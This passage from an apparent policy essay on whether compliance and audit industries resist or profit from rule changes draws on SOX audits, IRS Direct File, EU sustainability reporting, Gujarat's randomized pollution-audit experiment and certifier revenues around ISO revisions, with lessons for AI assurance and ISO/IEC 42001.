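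The accountants may be right that the audit is useful. GAO examined 100 cases from 2022 and 2023 in which companies corrected accounts they had already published. Among companies exempt from section 404(b), 73% reported both ineffective controls and serious weaknesses, compared with 59% of the others. Exempt companies are usually smaller, which may explain their weaker controls, so the comparison doesn't prove that the audit helps. But it gives investors a reason to want the audit that is unrelated to accountants' fees.

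### Free tax filing

Tax-software firms sell people the means to comply with the law rather than checking whether they have complied, so they resemble Vanta and Drata more than auditors. The average American taxpayer spends $150 and nine hours a year filing taxes, according to Nextgov's *IRS returns to relying on tax prep companies for free filing options* (2025), and the industry makes billions from its software.

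A free service from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would threaten that income directly. For years, a written agreement between the industry and the IRS prevented the agency from launching one. Under the same agreement, several firms offered free filing to people below an income limit, through a programme now called Free File. Money Digest's *The Easy Tax Filing System The IRS Is Getting Rid Of* reports that the restriction on the IRS expired in 2019. It also repeats an Associated Press estimate that tax companies spent more than $39 million lobbying Congress about free filing between 2006 and 2023. That is a little over $2 million a year, a small sum for an industry of this size. JBizNews' *How a free tax filing system from the government went from 296,000* (2026) puts federal lobbying at more than $103 million, which may include other subjects.

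The industry's next setback came in 2022, when a Democratic Congress gave the IRS $15 million to design a free filing system. The IRS piloted one, Direct File, in 2024 (TIGTA's *Direct File Activity for the 2025 Filing Season* (2026), an audit by the tax agency's inspector general). About 296,000 people used it in 2025. Republicans had promised, with the industry's support, to end Direct File, and the IRS closed it after they took control of Washington. The commissioner, Billy Long, attributed the closure to that summer's budget law, but the left-wing news site Common Dreams pointed out that the law only paid for a study of alternatives.

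The Treasury Department (2025), which wrote that study, put the cost of Direct File at $41 million for the 2025 season and said the true figure was higher because the service had diverted staff and money from other work. It preferred Free File, which covers more people and costs the government little. The American Coalition for Taxpayer Rights, which represents tax preparation and software companies, called the closure "in the best interests of American taxpayers and the IRS".

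At $41 million, Direct File cost about $138 per return, nearly what the average taxpayer pays to file now. But software costs a lot to build and little to copy, so the cost per return would probably have fallen if more people had used it. The campaign group Public Citizen says that 94% of users rated Direct File excellent or above average, while very few of the people eligible for Free File use it. Low participation would be a fair criticism of a mature service, but it is a weak one here because Direct File was only in its second year.

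This is the best evidence so far that a compliance industry can keep a better-liked alternative off the market. It doesn't prove that lobbying ended Direct File, because Republicans might have closed a new Democratic programme anyway. The earlier agreement is stronger evidence. For years the government promised in writing not to compete with tax preparers, so they didn't have to win an argument against a public filing service.

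### Sustainability reports

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) requires companies to report on matters such as emissions and working conditions, and to hire someone independent to check the report. It originally covered listed companies and any company that met two of three tests: a balance sheet of €25 million, turnover of €50 million, or 250 employees (Eubelius, a Belgian law firm). Now only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover have to report (Linklaters, 2026). The consultancy Nexio Projects estimates in *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026) that about 80% of the companies once covered no longer have to report.

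Legislators made this cut quickly. Parliament, the member states and the Commission began negotiating at the end of November 2025 and reached a deal on 9 December, according to JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal*. The new directive entered into force on 18 March 2026.

It is unclear how much auditors and consultants had invested in the CSRD. They had trained staff and written methods for a much larger market, and some of that work is now worth less. But fees probably fell by much less than 80%, because the largest companies remain and their reports take the most work. Most of the exempted companies had not started reporting, because in 2025 only the first group (large listed companies, banks and similar businesses with over 500 employees) had to publish CSRD reports. Auditors therefore mostly lost clients they were expecting but did not yet have, as happened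 with the smallest American companies in 2010.

Auditors kept their role for the companies still covered. Accountancy Europe (2026), a federation of accountants' associations, says "limited assurance" is still mandatory and the Commission must adopt a standard for it by July 2027. In limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and analyses figures, then says whether anything suggests that the report is wrong. According to Compliance & Risks' *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, legislators dropped the original plan to move later to "reasonable assurance", which requires much more testing and so costs more.

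Auditors therefore lost most of their expected clients and the prospect of a more expensive audit, but their remaining clients can't replace them with a cheaper kind of check. An explanatory factsheet like Accountancy Europe's doesn't show how hard auditors lobbied. They lost badly if they fought for the whole mandate, but they may be fairly satisfied if they concentrated on keeping their role.

### The experiment in Gujarat

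Gujarat's environmental auditors faced a change in how they got their work. In 1996, in response to petitions about pollution, the state's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to commission an annual audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, just as Larkfield, the imaginary maker of hiring software, chooses and pays its certifier. The auditor visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

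By 2009 the board, the factories and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories said they could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (roughly $200 to $300). That was less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making the numbers up.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, that had to have this kind of audit. A lottery assigned 233 of them to the new arrangement for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 stayed under the existing one.

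The researchers assigned each treatment factory an auditor at random and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, compared with the 24,000 that the other factories paid on average. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within two weeks. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

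(auditor's reading − repeat reading) ÷ standard deviation of the repeat readings

and averaged the results, so that an auditor who matched the engineers exactly scored zero. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Under the old system, auditors liked to report pollution just below the legal limit. The table gives the share of readings for particulates, or fine dust, that fell between 75% and 100% of the limit:

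| Factories | Auditors' readings | Repeat readings |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Once the board could expect honest reports, factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% fall in emissions.

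Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at the factories assigned to them by lottery. So the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But Duflo and colleagues introduced all the changes together and cannot say how much each one contributed. A regulator that copied only the lottery might see a much smaller improvement.

In both years, more auditors volunteered for the experiment than the researchers needed. The higher fee only partly explains this, because an auditor who had been inventing readings would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more on each audit to earn an extra 21,000. Some may have expected to keep inventing readings. Volunteering also risked little, because auditors could keep ordinary clients among the other factories.

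The factories opposed the audits through the Gujarat Dyestuff Manufacturers Association, which asked the High Court to scrap them, complaining that the board never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court dismissed the petition and ordered the board to start using the reports (Harvard Kennedy School (2016)).

### What the regulator adopted

The board's leaders approved the new design in 2012, but the High Court had imposed the original scheme and had to agree to any change. The reform took effect in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which funded part of the study. Under the reform, software assigned auditors at random and the board set their fees. The board was still assigning auditors by lottery in April 2020, according to a notice on Simpliance's page *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

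The board left out the repeat measurements. As of 2019, its officials read the audit reports but sent nobody to the factories to check them. One former official said the board had adopted only the practicable suggestions. 3ie thinks the reason could be a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, but no official would say why. If auditors did block the repeat measurements, they avoided checks that would have caught them lying, though they gave up the right to be chosen by their clients.

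The experiment found that auditors do better work when the factory doesn't choose and pay them, a result that the policy blog gulzar05 (2015) called obvious. The blog suggested that officials must have discussed such a reform many times, and that the study's real use was to overcome resistance inside the board. That would still be an important use. In AI assurance, there are many sensible proposals for more independent auditors but almost no experiments that a regulator could show to doubters.

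Other Indian states examined Gujarat's design but did not adopt it. Odisha and Andhra Pradesh had no compulsory third-party audits, so they would have had to build an audit system first. They let factories certify their own compliance instead. This counts against the idea that a regulator can redesign a rule more easily when no industry depends on it. Gujarat, the one state that already had auditors, adopted the better design, and its auditors were willing to work under it.

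India's national government introduced random assignment 12 years after the study came out, in Environment Audit Rules that took effect in August 2025, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*. Reforms of this kind are rare elsewhere too. When they published their results, Duflo and colleagues knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors. For example, three former SEC chairmen told Congress in 2002 that companies should have to change auditors periodically, but Congress left that requirement out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

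### Why some resistance works

The outcomes vary a lot, even within one profession:

| Change | What the industry stood to lose | Could clients see the cost? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standard for section 404(b), 2007 | Some procedures | Yes | Adopted |
| Exemptions from section 404(b), 2010 to 2020 | Some clients | Yes | Adopted |
| Direct File | Customers, to a public rival | Hardly | Closed after two seasons |
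| EU sustainability cuts | Most expected clients | Yes | Adopted |
| Random assignment in Gujarat | Its choice of clients | Yes | Adopted, without repeat measurements |

A compliance industry seems to be weakest when its own clients want the rule cut. Companies pay a lot for audits under section 404(b), and GAO found that the burden is proportionally heavier for smaller companies, which have trade associations and sympathetic politicians. The shareholders who benefit from the audits can rarely point to a fraud that one prevented. Tax software costs each customer $150 a year, too little to start a campaign over, so the software firms had most of the organised money on their side. Mancur Olson's theory predicts both results. Clients' power was more limited in Gujarat, where factories saw the bills and wanted the audits abolished but had to persuade the court that had ordered them.

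The industries' allies mattered more for their power than for their respectability. Large investors gave the accountants' case credibility and probably helped to keep the $75 million limit in 2012, but Congress and the SEC still exempted other companies. The tax-software firms' allies won an election. The certifiers who joined AlgorithmWatch in signing an open letter about the AI omnibus had a credible ally, as the accountants did, and also got a compromise.

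An industry's response also depends on whether a government wants to revise the industry's work or take it away. Auditors in Gujarat volunteered for stricter audits that paid properly, and American accountants kept working under the 2007 standard. The longest fight was over Direct File, which would have done the whole job for free. This fits the distinction between text, mandate and role, but "revision" covers changes that auditors may view very differently. Auditors can easily accept a new checklist, but repeat measurements can show that an auditor lied, and Gujarat's board never introduced them.

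Most AI certifiers are in the accountants' position, or a worse one. Larkfield knows what its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate costs, and no law stops it from leaving. The frontier developers who will pay for audits in Illinois are richer than all their auditors combined. If AI assurance follows the same pattern, clients are more likely to get the rules cut than auditors are to keep them unchanged. The risk of lock-in may be greater among firms that sell cheap subscriptions to thousands of small companies, because no single client pays enough to bother complaining.

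### The danger of picking cases

Anyone who compares a few well-known disputes can easily find what they were looking for. Direct File is famous because the tax preparation industry fought it and then got what it wanted. Hardly anyone would have written about a dull change to an audit standard that accountants accepted without comment. A sceptic about lock-in could make the opposite mistake by leaving out the tax firms, on the reasonable ground that they don't audit anyone. In the remaining cases, auditors mostly lost or went along with the change.

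These explanations were also developed after the outcomes were known. Visible costs, allies and the threat of abolition fit these disputes, but other conditions might fit them too. Gujarat and Brussels differ in their courts, their wealth and the honesty of their auditors, and there are too few cases to separate the effects of these differences. The sustainability cuts happened during a wider EU campaign to simplify business rules, and might have passed whatever auditors did.

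A fairer test would choose the rule changes before looking at who won. For example, researchers could list every change to audit duties that the SEC and the accounting oversight board proposed over 20 years, then record what each would have cost auditors, what auditors asked for and what happened. The list would include changes that nobody fought over, but it would still miss reforms that officials never proposed because they expected to lose. The IRS's long promise not to compete with tax software illustrates this problem.

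## Financial evidence: do compliance firms gain from changing rules?

Most of the firms in those disputes stood to lose customers. But new rules can also bring compliance firms extra work, because clients need someone to explain the rules, rewrite their procedures and check the result. If firms profit from change, they have little reason to resist it, contrary to the lock-in claim, and may even want more of it than is useful.

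Both ideas could be true of the same firm, depending on what changes.

### An illustrative calculation

Imagine a certifier, much larger than Brackwater, that earns £10 million a year from one standard and so expects £50 million over the next five years. The committee then revises the standard. The certifier spends £3 million on retraining auditors, rewriting procedures and renewing its accreditation, and earns £5 million from one-off audits that move clients to the new edition. These figures are invented.

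Over the five years, the certifier's gain is

transition income − retooling cost − lost fees

| What happens to demand | Transition income | Retooling cost | Lost fees | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | £5m | £3m | £0 | +£2m |
| New entrants take 4% of annual income | £5m | £3m | £2m | £0 |
| It halves | £5m | £3m | £25m | −£23m |

The certifier profits from a revision if it keeps its clients, but loses money overall if new entrants take more than 4% of its annual income. The possible loss is also far bigger than the possible gain. Suppose the certifier thinks a revision will probably leave demand unchanged but might halve it. If it puts the chance of halving above 8%, it should prefer no revision. A certifier could therefore profit from every routine revision and still oppose a review of whether management audits are worth having.

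The calculation treats fees as profit, which overstates both the transition gain and the later losses. If the transition audits cost more than £2 million to carry out, the certifier loses money even if every client stays.

### What the ISO/IEC 27001 revision paid

The closest precedent for a new edition of ISO/IEC 42001 is the 2022 revision of ISO/IEC 27001, the information security standard. It cut the number of controls from 114 to 93, of which 11 were new, 24 merged older ones and 58 updated existing ones. In *Transition Requirements for ISO/IEC 27001:2022* (2023), IAF, then the international association of accreditation bodies, set the rules that certifiers worldwide had to follow when moving certificates to the new edition.

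IAF thought the effect on organisations with a working security system "need not be significant", but each of them needed a transition audit, and any certificate for the old edition had to end by 31 October 2025. The audit took at least half an auditor's day if the certifier combined it with a recertification audit, and at least a full day otherwise. Brand Compliance's *Changes to transition requirements ISO 27001:2022*, a notice from a certification body, says the full-day minimum was half a day until IAF doubled it in February 2023.

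A compulsory minimum suits certifiers because no competitor can undercut them by skipping the work. There was also a decent reason for it, since IAF did not let auditors rely on documents alone, especially for technical controls, and half a day is not long to find out whether a new control works.

The amounts were probably modest. If the average client buys five auditor days a year (another invented figure), an extra half-day to a day adds 10% to 20% of one year's fees. The imaginary certifier would earn an extra £1 million to £2 million, well short of the £5 million in the example, unless it charged for more than the minimum.

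Adapting to the new standard probably cost certifiers little as well. In its *Technical Bulletin Transition to ISO IEC 27001 2022* (2022), UKAS asked certifiers to explain by 31 March 2023 how they had dealt with the changes. They also had to update their procedures and make sure their audit teams understood all the new controls. UKAS could then approve them from their paperwork, without first watching them carry out an audit. According to INAB's *Transition requirements for ISO 27001 2022*, the Irish accreditor planned to spend as little as half a day assessing each certifier remotely, and to charge extra if it had to visit the office.

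This light procedure matters for the 4% threshold. An established certifier could move to the new edition with a short review, while a newcomer still had to get accredited from scratch. The revision therefore gave newcomers hardly any chance to enter the market and posed little threat to established certifiers. A similar procedure would make a redesign of AI assurance look much less threatening to certifiers, but it would also make it harder for a better tester to replace them.

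### The boom that ended in 2018

Certifiers' accounts give some idea of what a bigger revision is worth. In 2015, ISO published new editions of its standards for quality management (ISO 9001) and environmental management (ISO 14001). Clients had three years to switch, until September 2018. Two of the largest certifiers, Bureau Veritas in France and SGS in Switzerland, are publicly traded, so they have to explain their results.

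Bureau Veritas' *Half-year financial report* (2019) shows what happened to its certification division after the deadline:

| Certification division | First half of 2018 | First half of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | €190.5m | €182.6m |
| Adjusted operating profit | €34.2m | €30.6m |
| Profit margin | 17.9% | 16.8% |

Bureau Veritas attributed the decline to "the absence of transition man-days", meaning auditors no longer had the extra work from the transition. The division was the only one of the company's six to shrink. Countries where it relied heavily on the revised standards, such as Germany and Japan, were among the worst affected, while revenue grew in France, Italy and China because it sold a wider range of audits there.

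Transition work was worth more than the €7.9 million (about 4%) fall in revenue suggests, because other certification work was growing at the same time. Bureau Veritas (2020) reports that growth returned to 6.7% in the last quarter of 2019, when the year-earlier quarter also came after the deadline. If other certification work had grown at that rate all along, transition work would have brought in about €19 million in the first half of 2018, or a tenth of the division's revenue. The true share was probably between 4% and 10%.

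For the imaginary certifier, the same share over a three-year transition would be £1.2 million to £3 million. This is a rough estimate. Bureau Veritas' division also sells food and social audits, which the revision did not affect, so a more specialised certifier would have earned relatively more. But Bureau Veritas called activity in 2018 "exceptionally high", so the earlier years of the transition presumably brought in less.

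Profit fell by €3.6 million, nearly half the fall in revenue, although the division's usual margin was about 18%. Transition audits may be unusually profitable because an extra day's work by an auditor already on the payroll adds little to costs. But even if almost half of the £5 million in the example were profit, that would be about £2.3 million, less than the £3 million spent on retooling. The certifier would then lose money on the revision without losing any clients.

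SGS's *Half Year Results 2019* (2019) similarly reports that income from both certification and training fell because customers had completed their transition in 2018. Certifiers earn training income from a revision because clients' staff need to learn the new edition. SGS also lost revenue in its transport business when car-parts suppliers finished moving to a new industry standard.

These accounts are good evidence that certifiers earn more while clients are switching editions. They are weaker evidence that certifiers gain overall, because neither company reports what it spent on retooling, and most of that spending would have come years before the boom ended. Clients also still needed a certificate from the same kind of firm after the revisions, so we can't tell from the accounts how Bureau Veritas would do if its clients wanted something other than a management audit.

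New standards may be better for certifiers than new editions of old ones. A certifier that can sell an additional certificate doesn't need to defend the old one. Bureau Veritas reported rapid growth in health and safety work after the new standard ISO 45001 came out, and it was already selling services for the GDPR and for a new privacy standard. Its revenue from new certification products grew by more than 25% in 2019.

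Bureau Veritas' growth figures are too broad to establish whether ISO/IEC 27001 produced the same boom. Certification was one of the company's strongest divisions in the first half of 2025, shortly before the ISO/IEC 27001 deadline, according to InvestMETS's *Bureau Veritas reports metals and minerals lift* (2025). In the first quarter of 2026, after the deadline, the division grew by only 2.3%, according to Sustainability Online's *Bureau Veritas sees organic revenue growth of 4.5% in Q1 2026* (2026). This timing fits a boom that ended with the deadline, but the division sells many other certificates, and the slowdown could have come from any of them.

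### Selling a delay

When a rule is postponed rather than revised, clients have more time and may put off paying for help. In the first half of 2019, a deadline for rules on hazardous substances in electronics helped SGS's testing for those substances grow at double-digit rates. SGS also said that cosmetics companies had postponed major studies in the same period, partly because of changes in American regulations.

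The AI omnibus gave companies such as Larkfield 16 more months to comply. Firms that sell compliance services therefore had an obvious interest in persuading them not to wait. Three examples of their marketing show how they tried:

| Firm | When it wrote | Message | What it recommends or sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGS, a certifier | Six days after the political deal | The extra time is "not a reason to postpone action" | Training, gap analysis, advice and AI testing |
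| usd, a security consultancy | Three days after the law took effect | Companies that relax will run short of time later | Help with ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act |
| Capgemini, a large consultancy | While the omnibus was still a proposal | "Why organisations should act now" | Using standards such as ISO's, whatever the timetable |

The advice is convenient, but that doesn't make it bad. SGS's *EU AI Act "Omnibus" Update* (2026) correctly states that the basic requirements for high-risk systems survived. Larkfield may well need a year to check whether its software treats women fairly and fix it if it doesn't. usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) also notes that some transparency duties still started in August 2026, which a company that had heard only about the delay could easily have missed.

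But some details in usd's article make the matter seem more urgent than it is. usd wrote that the start of the high-risk duties now depended on when standards became available, with December 2027 as the latest date for systems like Larkfield's. The Commission had originally proposed this, but legislators had replaced it with fixed dates. Readers might have worried that the duties could begin early. This looks like an honest mistake, since the proposal had been public for months, but it favours usd as the seller.

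Capgemini set out three scenarios: a delay with official guidance ready in time, a delay without it, and no delay. In the first, it recommended using other standards, such as ISO's, only to fill gaps in the guidance. In the other two, it suggested starting with those standards and switching to the official guidance when it arrived. Switching could mean paying for the work twice, but this approach could still be sensible for a company with no procedures, because most of what it learned about its own systems would be useful under any rules.

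This kind of advice could contribute to lock-in even though the firms giving it gain from change. SGS presents ISO/IEC 42001 as a foundation for meeting the AI Act's requirements, although the Commission had refused to accept it as the Act's quality management standard. If Larkfield follows this advice, it will have procedures, files and perhaps a certificate based on ISO/IEC 42001 before most of the European standards exist. Clients like Larkfield would then defend the template without SGS having to, because they would want Europe to accept the work they had already done, as the American technology companies did in JTC 21.

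Three advertisements can't show how common this is. A consultant who thought clients should wait would have little reason to publish an article about it, so marketing will tend to favour acting now. The advertisements also don't show that anyone bought the services.

### What each kind of firm would want

Law firms and consultancies sell advice, which is most valuable when the rules are new or confusing. Several law firms published free guides to Illinois's SB 315 and the AI omnibus, presumably to attract clients. These firms would probably welcome almost any redesign that leaves companies with duties to understand. They have more reason to dislike a short, clear and permanent rule, but they are unlikely to campaign against one because their clients would want it.

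Certifiers want the duty to last and the audits to continue, with an occasional new edition of the standard. They are much less comfortable with long uncertainty than lawyers, who can charge for explaining that nobody knows when a rule will start. Certifiers have to decide in the meantime whether to train auditors for it. BSI made this complaint about the omnibus, and SGS's postponed cosmetics studies suggest that clients hesitate too.

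A start-up that tests AI models has few fees to lose. The £400,000 a year that makes the difference between profit and loss for the certifier in the calculation above could be a start-up's entire income. The start-up should therefore welcome a move from management audits to model tests, and might lobby for one. However, it may not survive a two-year delay that would barely affect SGS. If it succeeds, it will also have its own methods to protect, and may become less keen on change.

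The table gives the reactions that these interests would lead one to expect:

| Change | Law firms and consultancies | Certifiers | Start-ups that test models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New edition, same kind of audit | Welcome | Usually welcome | Indifferent |
| Delay to a fixed date | Sell preparation | Tolerate, and sell preparation | Oppose if short of money |
| Delay with no fixed date | Mixed | Oppose | Oppose |
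| Model tests replace management audits | Welcome | Oppose, unless they can run the tests | Welcome |
| Repeal or a wide exemption | Dislike, but mostly stay quiet | Oppose | Oppose |

The last row is the only one where nearly everyone in the industry has the same interest, because a repeal brings certifiers no transition income to make up for lost clients. The sustainability cuts and the section 404(b) exemptions were changes of this kind. This helps explain why accountants resisted the exemptions but had adapted to a revised audit standard in 2007.

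Real companies can fit more than one column. SGS offers training, advice and technical tests of AI systems as well as certification, so it could replace some of its audit fees if the market moved towards testing. The ban on advising certification clients limits this, because SGS has to choose between advising and certifying each client. Still, a certifier with laboratories would probably resist model tests less than one that only audits procedures. If a future consultation proposed such tests, comparing the replies of these two kinds of certifier would be a good way to find out whether template-specific investment affects what firms ask for.

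The evidence behind the table is uneven. It is strongest for certifiers facing a new edition of a standard, where two large companies separately described the same boom and decline. The entries for law firms and consultancies are mostly guesses based on how they earn their money. Many are private partnerships, and even listed consultancies rarely say how much income a particular rule brings in. Start-ups publish even less. Surveys of what companies spend on regulatory change could help, but only if they separated the cost of switching to a new rule from the cost of obeying the old one, and many companies probably don't track the two separately.

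Bureau Veritas and SGS earned money when ISO revised a management standard. The biggest gap in this evidence is that neither company had to cope with the change that matters most for AI safety, in which customers stop trusting management standards and ask for direct tests instead. Their accounts are therefore a reason to expect certifiers to accept a better edition of ISO/IEC 42001, but they don't show whether certifiers would accept direct tests in its place.
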